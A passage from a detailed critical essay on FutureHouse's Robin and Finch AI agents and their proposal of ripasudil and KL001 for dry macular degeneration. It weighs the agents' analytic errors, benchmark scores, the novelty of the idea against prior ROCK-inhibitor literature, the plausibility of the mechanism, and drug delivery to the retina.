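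For the same reason, Ghareeb and colleagues are wrong to call ripasudil the "most potent" enhancer among the compounds they tested. In pharmacology, a drug is potent if it works at a low concentration. Ripasudil had the largest effect, but at five times the concentration of the compound with the next-largest effect, so on these data it could be the less potent of the two.

The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, writing that a definitive comparison would require other doses and longer incubation. But in the same sentence they treat ripasudil's lead as showing that Robin can progressively refine its hypotheses. If the two drugs work equally well at equal doses, the second round produced a more practical drug but not a stronger biological effect.

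A fair comparison would fit on one standard 96-well plate. Two drugs at five doses each, with six wells per dose, would take up 60 wells and leave 36 for controls. Ripasudil would also be a more realistic treatment if it worked as well at 10 µM as at 100 µM, since it is uncertain whether an eye drop could bring the RPE anywhere near the higher dose.

### How reliable Finch is

Benchmarks give a broader idea of how often Finch goes wrong than the disagreement over ripasudil does. FutureHouse introduced Finch together with BixBench, a set of questions that an agent answers by analysing real biological data. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* explains that BixBench grades models on whether their conclusions agree with those of scientists. According to ITIF, the Nature paper reports that Finch scored 47.9% on biostatistics tasks and 15.3% on bioinformatics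 tasks.

The researchers attribute the gap to the number of steps. A biostatistics task may need a single calculation, while a bioinformatics task usually needs a chain of decisions, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. The figures roughly fit this explanation. If Finch got each step right 47.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would get two steps right 23% of the time and three steps right 11% of the time. The observed 15.3% lies between these.

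Analysing a flow cytometry experiment also takes several steps, though the detailed prompt specified many of them. HyperAI Super Neural reports that Finch scored 100% on flow cytometry and 86% on RNA sequencing, but doesn't explain what counted as correct. It is also an unreliable source. It calls ripasudil "Lipasudil" and lists ezetimibe, which isn't in the preprint's table, among the drugs tested. Even if the 100% is right, it may only mean that Finch and a person identified the same drugs as effective. Both found ripasudil effective, but their estimates of the size of its effect differed by a factor of four.

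Finch's real success rate was probably higher than its low published scores on BixBench, because the benchmark had errors. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) found that some questions were too vague to have one answer and some reference answers were wrong. In some cases, the reference analysis had run DESeq2 on already normalised data. Phylo corrected a sample of 50 questions and retested several agents. Edison Analysis, from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off, scored 42.4% on the full benchmark and 78.0% on the corrected sample. Phylo sells a competing agent, which came first on both, but its rivals' scores also rose sharply.

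Agents have also improved a great deal since Finch analysed these data. In September 2026, the DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) reported a BixBench score of 82.4%. The report links to a "verify" version of the dataset, so the questions may differ from those Finch was given. On a different test of biological data analysis, Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first in November with 81.11%.

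Longer analyses remain harder. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published studies, along with a research objective and a general plan of analysis. The FutureHouse team used Finch in a similar way, but on a much smaller scale. The average attempt in *BixBench3* took 6.8 hours, and the best model, GPT 5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the requested results. Across all the models, the average score was 0.30 for results that came directly from the raw data and 0.24 for those that needed three or more stages. Stronger models have come out since August, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

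A scientist still couldn't tell from a good average score whether a particular result is right. Phylo points out that a flawed biological analysis doesn't crash like bad software and can produce a clean plot and a confident interpretation. With the 7.5, for example, Finch had the right drug and the right direction, and the effect was statistically significant, so the conclusion didn't look wrong. The problem came to light because a person analysed the same files.

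Running Finch several times would catch some errors of this kind. If nine runs gave 1.8 and one gave 7.5, the median would still be 1.8 and the odd result would stand out, though the mean would rise to 2.4. Repeated runs wouldn't catch a mistake that the prompt caused in all of them. Ghareeb and colleagues don't say whether they combined several runs for the ripasudil result.

A better prompt would also have helped, by telling Finch how to calculate the fold change and to report the average signals in the control and drug wells beside it. A reader who saw 1,000 and 1,750 next to a claimed 7.5-fold increase would have noticed the problem at once.

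## Whether the idea was new

An agreed figure for ripasudil's effect would still leave open whether Robin had proposed anything new. In the preprint's abstract, Ghareeb and colleagues write that nobody had ever proposed the drug for dry AMD. Readers soon pointed to earlier papers that proposed ROCK inhibitors for AMD. Both can be right, because the finding combines four claims:

- ROCK inhibitors increase phagocytosis in RPE cells.
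- ROCK inhibitors might treat some form of AMD.
- ROCK inhibitors might treat dry AMD by increasing phagocytosis.
- Ripasudil in particular might do this.

Other researchers had published the effect on phagocytosis and the general link to AMD years before May 2025. The proposal for dry AMD and the choice of ripasudil for it both seem to be new, but they were close to published work.

### ROCK inhibitors and phagocytosis

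Müller and co-workers had already used a ROCK inhibitor in 2018 to increase phagocytosis in human RPE cells full of stress fibres. In *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity* (2021), Mao and Finnemann then worked out ROCK's role in normal phagocytosis.

They first measured the activity of RhoA, the switch protein that turns ROCK on, in tissue from the back of rats' eyes. In normal rats, RhoA activity dipped around the morning peak of phagocytosis. Half an hour after the lights came on, it was 28% lower than an hour before light and 43% lower than two hours after light. In RCS rats, which lack the receptor MerTK and can't swallow outer segments, RhoA activity stayed level. This suggested that MerTK helps the cell swallow by turning down RhoA, and therefore ROCK.

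If so, a drug that blocks ROCK should make up for missing MerTK signals. Mao and Finnemann gave pig outer segments to cultured rat RPE cells and kept them at 20°C for an hour, which is warm enough for the segments to stick but too cold for the cells to swallow them. They washed off the loose segments, warmed the cells to 37°C and added Y-27632 to some of them. They counted how many of the attached segments had an actin cup beneath them after 10 minutes, and how much the cells had swallowed after three hours:

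| Cells | Segments with a cup, no drug | Segments with a cup, Y-27632 | Increase in swallowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cells without Protein S, which activates MerTK | 13% | 75% | about 6-fold |
| RCS cells, which have no MerTK | 9% | 80% | 2.6-fold |

The drug didn't change how many outer segments stuck to the cells, so it affected only how the cells engulfed them. It also worked in tissue from RCS rats. Mao and Finnemann opened the rats' eyes, removed the retina and left some debris from the animals' own outer segments on the RPE. After two hours, only the RPE treated with Y-27632 contained outer-segment material.

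This is better evidence than Robin's bead test in some ways, because the cells came straight from animals and were eating outer segments. But when normal cells had Protein S, adding Y-27632 didn't change how many cups they formed, presumably because MerTK had already turned ROCK down. People with dry AMD generally have a working *MERTK* gene, so a ROCK inhibitor might help them much less than it would help someone without one. Müller and co-workers' result is more encouraging, because the drug helped cells that had no known fault in MerTK.

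Even the type of test had been used before. *Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor Treatment Promotes Proliferation and Phagocytosis* (2020) reports that Y-27632 increased the uptake of fluorescent beads by cells of the trabecular meshwork, the tissue that drains fluid from the eye. Those researchers also used flow cytometry.

### ROCK inhibitors and AMD

Most earlier proposals to use ROCK inhibitors in AMD concerned the wet form. Halász and Townes-Anderson (2016), in *ROCK inhibitors in ocular disease*, list AMD among the conditions that involve ROCK. Their main example is AMA0428, a ROCK inhibitor that reduced blood vessel growth, inflammation and scarring in an animal model of wet AMD.

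Yamaguchi, Nakao and colleagues (2017) devote a section of *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases* to AMD. They describe both dry and wet AMD, but they base their case for treatment on macrophages, new vessels and scarring. They cite evidence that signalling through ROCK2, one of the enzyme's two forms, increases with age and alters the macrophages involved in vessel growth. They don't discuss phagocytosis by the RPE.

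Some researchers had already studied ROCK inhibitors in RPE cells. Kamao, Miki and Kiryu (2019), in *ROCK Inhibitor-Induced Promotion of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cell Motility during Wound Healing*, found that Y-27632 made the cells move faster and close gaps in a cell layer sooner. They hoped to use it to treat AMD patients whose RPE had torn. Kitahata, Ichikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Transient rho-associated coiled-coil containing kinase (ROCK) inhibition on human retinal pigment epithelium*, studied ROCK inhibitors as a way to preserve RPE cells for transplants into people with AMD.

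Retinal Physician's *Rho Kinase Inhibitors for Diabetic Macular Edema* describes AR-13503, the active form of Aerie Pharmaceuticals' glaucoma drug netarsudil. Aerie was developing AR-13503 with wet AMD as one possible use.

Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet AMD. Their own claim concerns dry AMD and a different mechanism, so papers about new blood vessels don't refute it.

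### Dry AMD by way of phagocytosis

The preprint claims that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD because of their effect on phagocytosis. Tran reports that FutureHouse later made a broader claim, that to its knowledge no other group had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD for any reason. None of the papers above contradicts either claim. It is hard to be certain that Robin was first, though, because drug patents often list many possible diseases, and a patent on a ROCK inhibitor could have included dry AMD.

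Treating AMD by increasing phagocytosis was not itself a new idea. In 2018, Inana and colleagues had used fluid from umbilical cord cells to restore uptake in cells from AMD donors. In *The Role of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cells in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (2023), Si, Zheng and Zhao write that other researchers had already proposed phagocytosis as a target for AMD drugs.

By 2021, a reader could have learned that phagocytosis declines in AMD, that ROCK inhibitors increase it, and that doctors already prescribe ROCK inhibitors as eye drops. Mao and Finnemann had suggested combining ROCK inhibitor eye drops with an anti-inflammatory drug to treat retinal disease, but in people with faulty MerTK rather than for AMD.

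They had a good reason to start there, because a lack of MerTK is known to destroy the retina, while nobody has shown that poor phagocytosis causes AMD. Robin's proposal was more original than theirs but also more likely to be wrong, because it extended the idea to AMD, where the evidence is weaker.

### A conventional search for the same effect

Before Robin, Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020) had tested 1,600 compounds that had reached clinical evaluation to find ones that increase phagocytosis. In their paper, *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, they name AMD among the diseases with poor phagocytosis and suggest that increasing it might help in many of them.

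The team grew RPE from human embryonic stem cells for 13 days in 384-well plates. It gave the cells each compound at 10 µM for an hour, then added fluorescent outer segments for three hours, the same timing that FutureHouse later used. Software counted the segments and the cells in microscope images. The team left out Gas6, a protein that activates MerTK, because it wanted drugs that work without MerTK.

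A compound counted as a hit if the number of segments per cell was at least three standard deviations from the average in two or more of four runs. Twelve compounds passed, some by raising the count and some by lowering it. Three of them glowed on their own, and others failed when the team bought fresh supplies and repeated the test. The only remaining compounds that raised the count were pyrithione zinc and the antibiotic ramoplanin. Pyrithione zinc worked at 20 µM but not at the 10 µM used in the screen.

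Schreiter and colleagues then checked whether ramoplanin was raising the count only by blocking digestion. They used microscopy, flow cytometry and a protein test to compare it with chloroquine, which does block digestion. Undigested segments remained after 24 hours in cells given chloroquine, but cells given ramoplanin cleared them normally. Ramoplanin also improved swallowing in RPE grown from a patient with a *MERTK* mutation.

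Two of the 1,600 compounds in this library succeeded, so a researcher who picked 20 at random would have about a 1 in 40 chance of including one of them. FutureHouse tested at most about 20 treatments and found two that it called hits. The comparison favors Robin, because Schreiter and colleagues set a stricter standard and used outer segments. But reading the literature first clearly saved a lot of testing.

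The screen found an antibiotic, which reading the literature probably wouldn't have turned up, since an antibiotic is not an obvious way to increase phagocytosis by RPE cells. Robin's hit, by contrast, was a drug that other researchers had already shown to work in RPE cells.

### The paper behind Y-27632

Ghareeb and colleagues looked into why Robin had suggested Y-27632. They found that its literature search included "a single paper" in which the drug improved phagocytosis in "low-phagocytic" RPE cells from human donors. The reference number they give leads to the review by Si and colleagues, who don't mention Y-27632 or ROCK inhibitors in the main text. Si and colleagues instead suggest two other targets for phagocytosis, the vitamin A enzyme RPE65 and the receptor CD36, and argue that autophagy is a better target than phagocytosis.

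The preprint correctly cites the same review a few lines earlier for the decline of phagocytosis in AMD, so the second citation is probably a mistake. The description best matches a 2018 study by Müller and co-workers, who used cells from adult human donors, compared cells with high and low phagocytosis, and linked the drug's effect to actin. That study is not in the preprint's reference list. If it is the one described, it contributed more than any other paper to Robin's first hit.

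Another citation looks wrong. The preprint cites Mao and Finnemann's 2012 chapter on laboratory methods to support the statement that Y-27632 can restore phagocytosis in RPE cells. Their 2021 paper, the next item in the reference list, fits much better. The researchers clearly knew of the 2021 paper, but Robin may have missed it if its search found only one paper on the drug's effect.

Silvia Finnemann of Fordham University was an author of both the 2018 and the 2021 studies. She is also a co-author of the Nature paper, *A Multi-agent System for Automating Scientific Discovery* (2026), though not of the preprint. Her involvement suggests that a leading specialist found the idea worth pursuing, but it doesn't show that the idea was new to her.

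FutureHouse could test how much Robin depended on the 2018 study by rerunning Robin without that study in the search results. If Y-27632 dropped off the list, Robin had mainly found one very relevant paper and applied it to the disease it was given. If the drug stayed near the top, Robin had probably worked from its general reading about actin and ROCK. The drug might well stay, because Robin also suggested ROCK inhibitors for three of ten other diseases.

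### The choice of ripasudil

Once Y-27632 had worked, ripasudil was an easy choice. In Halász and Townes-Anderson's 2016 table of ROCK inhibitors, it is the only one approved for an eye disease. According to the same table, it blocks both forms of ROCK at slightly more than a third of the concentration Y-27632 needs, at least in tests on isolated enzymes.

In preliminary experiments, Mao and Finnemann had already increased the uptake of outer segments by RPE cells with two other ROCK inhibitors, one of which was H-1152 at 5 µM. H-1152 is almost the same molecule as ripasudil, with a methyl group where ripasudil has a fluorine atom.

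Researchers had also tried ripasudil in other retinal diseases. *Translational Research in Retinopathy of Prematurity* reports that ripasudil eye drops reduced abnormal vessel growth in an animal model of that disease, which affects premature babies, and that a clinical trial was under way.

Yamaguchi and colleagues came closest to proposing ripasudil for AMD. They noted that the drug reaches the retina and choroid of rabbits when given as eye drops, and suggested that such drops could benefit patients with retinal diseases, including AMD. But they knew of no study of ripasudil in the animal model of wet AMD, and they didn't single out the dry form. The preprint's claim about ripasudil and dry AMD therefore holds, but only because it is so specific.

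### How obvious the step was

Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had no part in the work, told Tran that the preprint made him search online for earlier proposals of the same treatment. He said the system's value "rises and falls" with whether the idea had been proposed before. He thought the researchers readily admit that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. He found the tools interesting but doubted the claim to have fully automated discovery.

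FutureHouse, by contrast, said that people would have found it very difficult to reach the hypothesis without its agents. But it also said that the discovery was not yet a "move-37" moment, referring to a move that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later admired it.

Andrew White, FutureHouse's co-founder and head of science, welcomed comments on Twitter that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because they meant people believed it. He told Tran that people could debate how obvious it was, but that it would help patients. His reply doesn't answer Kording, who had asked what Robin contributed. It also assumes that the drug works in patients, which nobody had tested.

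By 2018, both the decline in phagocytosis in AMD cells and the effect of a ROCK inhibitor had been published. The best evidence on FutureHouse's side is that nobody seems to have published a proposal to use ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD in the next seven years. But a specialist could have thought of it and not published it, having decided that the link between phagocytosis and the disease was too uncertain to justify the work.

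Both sides are probably right, because the step looks easy to someone who studies phagocytosis in the RPE and much harder to a drug developer who has never read that literature. FutureHouse could have measured how obvious the step was by asking ten RPE specialists, before announcing the result, which drugs they would try. It is too late to do this for ROCK inhibitors, but FutureHouse could do it for Robin's suggestions in other diseases.

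### The case for recombination

Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin formed new hypotheses by combining findings already in the literature, and they regard this as its purpose. They don't claim that it discovered new biology when it chose these drugs.

Dabrafenib is their main example of a missed connection. The drug blocks BRAF, an enzyme that helps switch on two others, ERK1 and ERK2. In 2008, Lahne and Gale reported that damage to the inner ear activates ERK1 and ERK2 in the cells that support the hair cells, which detect sound, and that this activation promotes hair cell death. Someone who connected this finding with dabrafenib's known action could have suggested the drug to protect hearing years before a screen found that use in 2020. Later experiments in mice showed that the drug protects against hearing loss caused by the cancer drug cisplatin.

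The ROCK case is similar, with a delay of about seven years. But dabrafenib has protected hearing in living animals, while the 2025 evidence for ripasudil came from cells in a dish. The dabrafenib example also supports screening as much as reading the literature, since a screen found the connection.

Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who wrote a 2026 Nature commentary on Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, largely agrees with the researchers' account. According to Clinical Laboratory International, he noted that the hypotheses that held up in both papers mostly recombine known facts, such as how a drug acts or what a pathway does. He considers it an open question whether such systems can go further.

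It makes no difference to a patient whether a treatment came from new biology or from two old papers, and people find many new uses for drugs by combining existing findings. But the result of combining them depends on every link being true. The link from ROCK to phagocytosis is well supported, but the link from phagocytosis to dry AMD is not, and joining the two doesn't strengthen the second.

When the Nature paper came out, FutureHouse made its clearest claim to originality for a different candidate, KL001. In their May 2026 update, Rodriques and colleagues write that Robin proposed using KL001 to increase phagocytosis by changing the RPE cells' daily rhythm, and that to their knowledge nobody had suggested this mechanism before. This idea also starts from a known fact, that phagocytosis follows a daily rhythm, but it is a bigger step than going from one ROCK inhibitor to another.

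## The experiments added for the 2026 Nature paper

The two main experimental additions to the Nature paper are KL001 and a test in primary human RPE cells, which researchers grow from donated eyes rather than from a long-established cell line. Rodriques and colleagues announce both in their May 2026 update but give no figures for either.

The abstract changed too, mostly towards narrower claims. The table compares the wording of Ghareeb and colleagues in the preprint with the Nature abstract, as quoted by Marginal Revolution:

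| | Preprint, May 2025 | Nature paper, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Robin automates | "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" | "hypothesis generation and data analysis for experimental biology" |
| What Robin contributed to the experiments | "experimental plans" | "experimental directions" |
| Candidates named | ripasudil | ripasudil and KL001 |
| What the tests did | "validated" the candidate | "confirmed in vitro efficacy" |
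| ABCA1 | "a critical lipid efflux pump" | "a lipid efflux pump" |

"Directions" is the more accurate word because people worked out the protocols. Both abstracts still end with the claim that Robin is the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new treatment candidate, although people ran every experiment.

### The test in primary RPE cells

FutureHouse's update doesn't name the drug that the team tested in primary cells, and neither does the matching statement that Ghareeb and colleagues published through Edison Scientific, FutureHouse's commercial spin-off. The team presumably tested ripasudil, the leading candidate, and perhaps KL001 as well.

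Both statements confusingly call the cells "primary human retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) stem cells". Adult RPE cells don't divide in the eye, but some start dividing again in a dish and can then mature back into RPE. Researchers call these adult RPE stem cells. BioWorld's *IND-enabling studies of adult RPE stem cell product for dry AMD* describes such cells, which the Neural Stem Cell Institute and its partners take from the RPE of donated cadaver eyes. The Nature team probably used similar cells.

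Such cells are a harder test than ARPE-19 because a ROCK inhibitor may have less to improve in them. When mature, they should have few stress fibres for the drug to dissolve. They should also have working MerTK, and in Mao and Finnemann's experiments, Y-27632 didn't help normal rat cells form more cups when MerTK was active. A drug could therefore double the signal in ARPE-19 but do very little in good primary cells. If it worked in both, the case for it would be much stronger.

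How much stronger this evidence is depends on how the team grew the cells. RPE stem cells lose many of their RPE features while they divide and take time to regain them, so testing too early would again mean using cells full of stress fibres. Finnemann also worked on the 2018 study by Müller and co-workers, which tested a ROCK inhibitor on RPE grown from adult stem cells, so the new test may have used the same type of cell. If so, a good result would confirm that ripasudil acts like other ROCK inhibitors but add little to the case for ROCK inhibitors as a class.

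The number of donors also matters, because the response may vary between people. If a drug did nothing and the signal were equally likely to rise or fall in each donor's cells, it would still rise in all of them one time in eight with three donors, but only one time in 64 with six.

Neither statement gives the number of donors, their ages or whether they had AMD. Both also omit the dose, the particles the cells engulfed, the size of the effect and any check for toxicity. Outside accounts of the Nature paper don't fill these gaps. ITIF and Clinical Laboratory International don't mention primary cells, and *Put the Lab in the Loop* refers only to human eye cells. The only description of the result in these sources is FutureHouse's word "validation".

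The revised figure for ripasudil, 1.89-fold, probably comes from the preprint's ARPE-19 data, so using it to fill the gap would be a mistake.

The missing toxicity data matter because the preprint's test used a high dose of ripasudil (100 µM) and lasted only four hours. Damage that takes days to appear wouldn't show up in a test that short, and people with dry AMD would probably need treatment for years.

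Primary cells also differ from the cells that a treatment would have to help. The macula is a small part of the retina, so unless the researchers cut it out separately, most of their cells came from elsewhere. Cells from healthy donors may also take up outer segments normally and have no deficit to correct. Robin had suggested patients' own cells as one option. *NIH researchers identify potential AMD drugs with stem-cell based research tool* (National Eye Institute, 2021) describes another, a model that uses RPE made from stem cells. These cells form drusen deposits when complement, a part of the immune system, is activated. The institute's team used the model to find two drug candidates for dry AMD, so testing ripasudil in it would be a natural next step.

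### KL001 and cryptochrome

Hirota and colleagues found KL001 by giving compounds to cells and looking for changes in the cells' daily rhythm, without choosing a target in advance (*Identification of small molecule activators of cryptochrome*, 2012). KL001 binds cryptochrome, a protein in the cell's daily clock, and stops the cell from breaking it down, which makes each cycle of the clock longer.

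The clock is a loop with a delay, and each cycle takes about 24 hours. Two proteins, CLOCK and BMAL1, switch on many genes, including those for cryptochrome and its partner, period. Cryptochrome and period slowly build up until they shut off CLOCK and BMAL1, and so stop their own production. The cell marks cryptochrome for destruction with a small tag, ubiquitin. Once enough cryptochrome is gone, CLOCK and BMAL1 start again.

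If cryptochrome lasts longer, the "off" part of the cycle does too. In a simple model, cryptochrome falls from a peak $C_0$ to the level $C_1$ at which the genes switch back on, and its half-life is $h$. The fall takes

$$t = h \log_2\!\left(\frac{C_0}{C_1}\right)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the level has to fall eightfold and the half-life is two hours. The fall then takes three half-lives, or six hours. If a drug raises the half-life to three hours and nothing else changes, the fall takes nine hours and a 24-hour cycle lengthens to 27 hours.

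### Why a clock drug might affect phagocytosis

Researchers can see the morning burst of phagocytosis by counting the packets inside the RPE in eyes taken from animals at different hours. In most species the burst doesn't need light to trigger it each day. DeVera, Dixon and colleagues (2022), in *The Circadian Clock in the Retinal Pigment Epithelium Controls the Diurnal Rhythm*, attribute it to a clock in the RPE itself. This helps Robin's idea because a drug could in principle change the rhythm by acting on the RPE alone.

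Mice without the β5 part of the integrin receptor lose the daily burst and, later, some of their vision. They also engulf less material overall, so either the loss of the burst or the reduced engulfment could explain the vision loss.

The rhythm also connects KL001 to ripasudil. Mao and Finnemann found that RhoA, which activates ROCK, is less active in normal rats around the morning burst. Ripasudil may therefore imitate a change that already happens in the RPE every morning. A clock drug such as KL001 would act further upstream, on whatever sets the timing of that change.

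It is much less clear why slowing the clock should *increase* phagocytosis. If each burst stayed the same size, a 27-hour clock would produce one-ninth fewer bursts than a 24-hour clock over the same period. In a living eye, daily light would probably keep the clock at 24 hours, so the burst would come later in the day. Over the long run, the RPE can't remove more outer segment than the photoreceptors grow, or the outer segments would keep getting shorter.

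KL001 must therefore do something besides slow the timing. Most plausibly, extra cryptochrome changes the activity of genes that control phagocytosis. Rodriques and colleagues say Robin proposed "modulating" the cells' daily rhythm, which doesn't specify whether the drug should change the timing of phagocytosis or its overall level.

### What a three-hour test can tell

KL001 had four hours to act if the team tested it on the same schedule as the drugs in the preprint. In that time, a clock slowed from a 24-hour to a 27-hour cycle would fall about 27 minutes behind the clock in untreated cells (4 − 4 × 24/27 ≈ 0.44 hours). That delay is too short to explain a large rise in uptake.

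Averaging across the cells makes a timing effect even harder to see. Each cell in a dish has its own daily clock, and the clocks drift apart without a shared signal. FutureHouse left the cells for seven days without changing the liquid, so by the day of the test they were probably at different points in their daily cycles. Delaying them all by half an hour would move some closer to their peak and others further away, so the average would stay about the same. The fresh serum added with the drug may have reset the clocks, but the control cells received fresh serum too.

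A direct effect of cryptochrome on genes is more plausible in four hours, though the time is still short. With a half-life of two hours, a cell replaces half its cryptochrome every two hours. If KL001 stopped the breakdown completely and production stayed constant, the amount after four hours would be

$$1 + \frac{4 \ln 2}{2} \approx 2.4$$

times the starting level. But the cell would then have to change the activity of other genes and make or lose enough of their proteins to affect uptake, all before the test ended.

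KL001 may instead work through something unrelated to the clock. At 50 µM it may bind other proteins, or raise the bead signal just by making the compartments inside the cell more acidic. A higher signal in this test is therefore evidence that KL001 affects RPE cells, but very weak evidence that the clock is involved.

A longer experiment could separate these explanations. The researchers could synchronize the cells' clocks, then measure uptake every four hours for three days, with and without KL001. If the drug only slowed the clock to 27 hours, the gap between the treated and untreated peaks would grow by three hours with each cycle. If it raised uptake equally at every hour, a change in overall gene activity or some other effect would be a more likely cause than a slower clock.

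They could also remove cryptochrome from RPE cells, which should abolish the effect if KL001 works through it. A simpler check would use KL101 and TH301, which, according to Neuroscience News' *KL101*, were the first molecules to target the two forms of cryptochrome selectively. If KL001 increased phagocytosis but KL101 and TH301 did not, alone or together, cryptochrome would be an unlikely explanation.

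### KL001 was already in the preprint

The preprint's dose table lists KL001 at 50 µM, citing Hirota and colleagues for the dose, so FutureHouse had very likely tested the compound by May 2025, a year before announcing it as a candidate. The preprint's text reports no result for it.

The team may have run new experiments that made KL001 look better, or it may have re-examined the old ones. A modest increase would have seemed unimportant next to 7.5-fold for ripasudil, but respectable next to 1.89-fold. If KL001 was chosen from the original 20 or so treatments in this way, its effect needs to be repeated in a new experiment.

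Accounts of the Nature paper say little about how well KL001 works. The abstract claims it is effective in vitro, and Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* calls it a "second hit", but neither gives a number. *Put the Lab in the Loop* counts two effective drugs, but the two it describes are Y-27632 and ripasudil, not KL001.

### Ripasudil is the stronger candidate

Ripasudil has much better support than KL001. Its fold change in ARPE-19 cells is now reasonably clear, and it belongs to a class of drugs already known to increase phagocytosis in RPE cells. KL001 lacks comparable earlier work on phagocytosis, and its proposed mechanism is a poor fit for such a short test.

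Ripasudil and KL001 differ even more in practical terms. Ripasudil is an approved eye drop, so it already has a formulation, a manufacturing process and a safety record for at least one use in the eye. Rodriques and colleagues say that nobody has used KL001 in humans. KL001 has no approved use, so it would be wrong to call it a repurposed drug. A developer would have to start with basic toxicology and might well have to redesign the molecule.

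Safety could be a particular problem for a clock drug, because almost every tissue has a clock that controls many genes. In the retina, the clock regulates claudin-5, a protein that helps seal the blood vessels. Persistently suppressing claudin-5 made RPE cells waste away in mice on a cholesterol-rich diet, and in nonhuman primates when researchers suppressed it in the macula. KL001 strengthens the inhibition of BMAL1, which regulates the claudin-5 gene, so anyone developing KL001 for AMD would need to check early that it doesn't cause similar damage.

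## How far ripasudil has come as a treatment for dry macular degeneration

Ripasudil's record as a medicine is in treating glaucoma and diseases of the cornea. As of early December 2026, it seemed to have been tested for dry AMD only in cells. Web and news searches found no animal study, clinical trial, licensing deal or independent replication of FutureHouse's result. The searches didn't directly cover patent databases or jRCT, Japan's trial registry, so they could have missed a patent filing or a small Japanese trial. Patent offices also usually keep applications secret for 18 months, which would hide any filed since June 2025.

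Rodriques and colleagues mention no animal work, trial or commercial partner in their May 2026 update. In 2025 they described Robin as a way to "propose and pre-clinically validate" treatments. Drug developers normally use "preclinical" for a whole programme of laboratory, animal and toxicology studies, and a four-hour test on cells is only the start of such a programme.

### Ripasudil as a medicine

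Japan approved ripasudil, a glaucoma eye drop made by Kowa, in September 2014. The drug lowers pressure in the eye by helping fluid drain through the trabecular meshwork. Patients take one drop of a 0.4% solution twice a day. According to the label published by PMDA, Japan's drug regulator, it is only for people whom other glaucoma drugs don't help enough or don't suit.

Ripasudil strongly inhibits ROCK in a test tube. According to *Rho Kinase (ROCK) Inhibitors for the Treatment of Glaucoma*, it halves the activity of ROCK1 at 0.051 µM and of ROCK2 at 0.019 µM.

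Ripasudil's main side effect is eye redness. In an eight-week trial described in *Use of Rho kinase Inhibitors in Ophthalmology*, 65% of patients on the 0.4% drop had red eyes, compared with 13% on placebo. *ROCK Inhibitors in Corneal Diseases and Glaucoma* describes a year-long study that enrolled 388 patients, in which 75% had redness, 21% had inflamed eyelids and 17% had allergic conjunctivitis. A 12-month survey of patients after the launch found no new safety problems. PMDA's *再審査報告書* (2023), the regulator's review after eight years on the market, left the approved use unchanged.

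A newer drop that combines ripasudil with the glaucoma drug brimonidine has a more serious warning. According to its label, also from PMDA, doctors have to check patients regularly for clouding of the cornea accompanied by new blood vessels. Brimonidine may be the cause, but the warning is still relevant to anyone planning years of treatment with ripasudil.

Kowa's own newer trials test ripasudil for conditions of the cornea. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of K-321 Eye Drops* lists a phase 3 trial in 107 people with Fuchs dystrophy, in which the cells that keep the cornea clear die off. A surgeon removes the diseased patch, and the drug is supposed to help neighbouring cells fill the gap. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study to Investigate the Safety and Efficacy of Ripasudil (K-321)* lists a completed phase 3 trial in 331 people who had swollen corneas after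 cataract surgery. A European trial in Fuchs dystrophy ended in October 2025, according to CTIS's *A Phase 3 Study to Investigate the Safety and Efficacy of Ripasudil*.

Early results in the cornea are promising. *Clinical Evaluation of Ripasudil for Corneal Edema* describes a study without a control group in which the cornea cleared in 22 of 23 eyes, after about four weeks on average. But the cornea is the easiest part of the eye to treat, because eye drops land directly on it.

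Other researchers have also given ripasudil to RPE cells. *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* lists AMD among the diseases that such inflammation can lead to. The paper concerns inflammation rather than phagocytosis, so it doesn't anticipate Robin's argument, but it brings earlier work a little closer to Robin's proposal.

### Whether drops can reach the RPE

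FutureHouse exposed its cells to 100 µM ripasudil for about four hours. The marketed eye drop is more than 100 times as concentrated, but tears wash much of it away, and the rest has to get from the front of the eye to the back.

*Vascular Normalization by ROCK Inhibitor* (2016) reports how much reached the retina in mice. For rabbits, the best source is PMDA's *薬物動態試験の概要文*, Kowa's summary of its own studies for the regulator. Kowa gave pigmented rabbits drops of radioactively labelled ripasudil and measured the radioactivity in each tissue. The rabbit figures below are rough conversions that treat all of the radioactivity as ripasudil:

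| Where | Concentration of ripasudil |
|---|---|
| FutureHouse's ARPE-19 cells | 100 µM |
| Mouse retina, after 0.4% drops | 3.8–10.4 µM |
| Rabbit retina and choroid, after one 1.0% drop | about 20 µM |
| Rabbit retina and choroid, after a week of 1.0% drops twice a day | about 120 µM |
| Rabbit vitreous (the gel that fills the eye), after one 1.0% drop | about 0.5 µM |

The 120 µM is higher than the dose in the cell test, but Kowa used a drop 2.5 times as strong as the marketed one, and some of the radioactivity came from breakdown products. In the iris and ciliary body, which also contain a lot of pigment, about 42% of the radioactivity was still ripasudil a day after the last drop. If the percentage is the same at the back of the eye and the level rises in proportion to the dose, the marketed drop would give about 120 × 0.4 × 0.42 ≈ 20 µM of ripasudil there.

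Most of that is probably bound to melanin, the dark pigment in the RPE and choroid. In a test tube, melanin took up 62% of the ripasudil from a 6.25 µM solution. Bound drug can't block ROCK until it comes off the pigment. Two weeks after a single drop, the rabbits' retina and choroid still held 28% of the peak radioactivity. So the drug collects in the right cells, but probably mostly in an inactive form, and nobody has measured how much is free.

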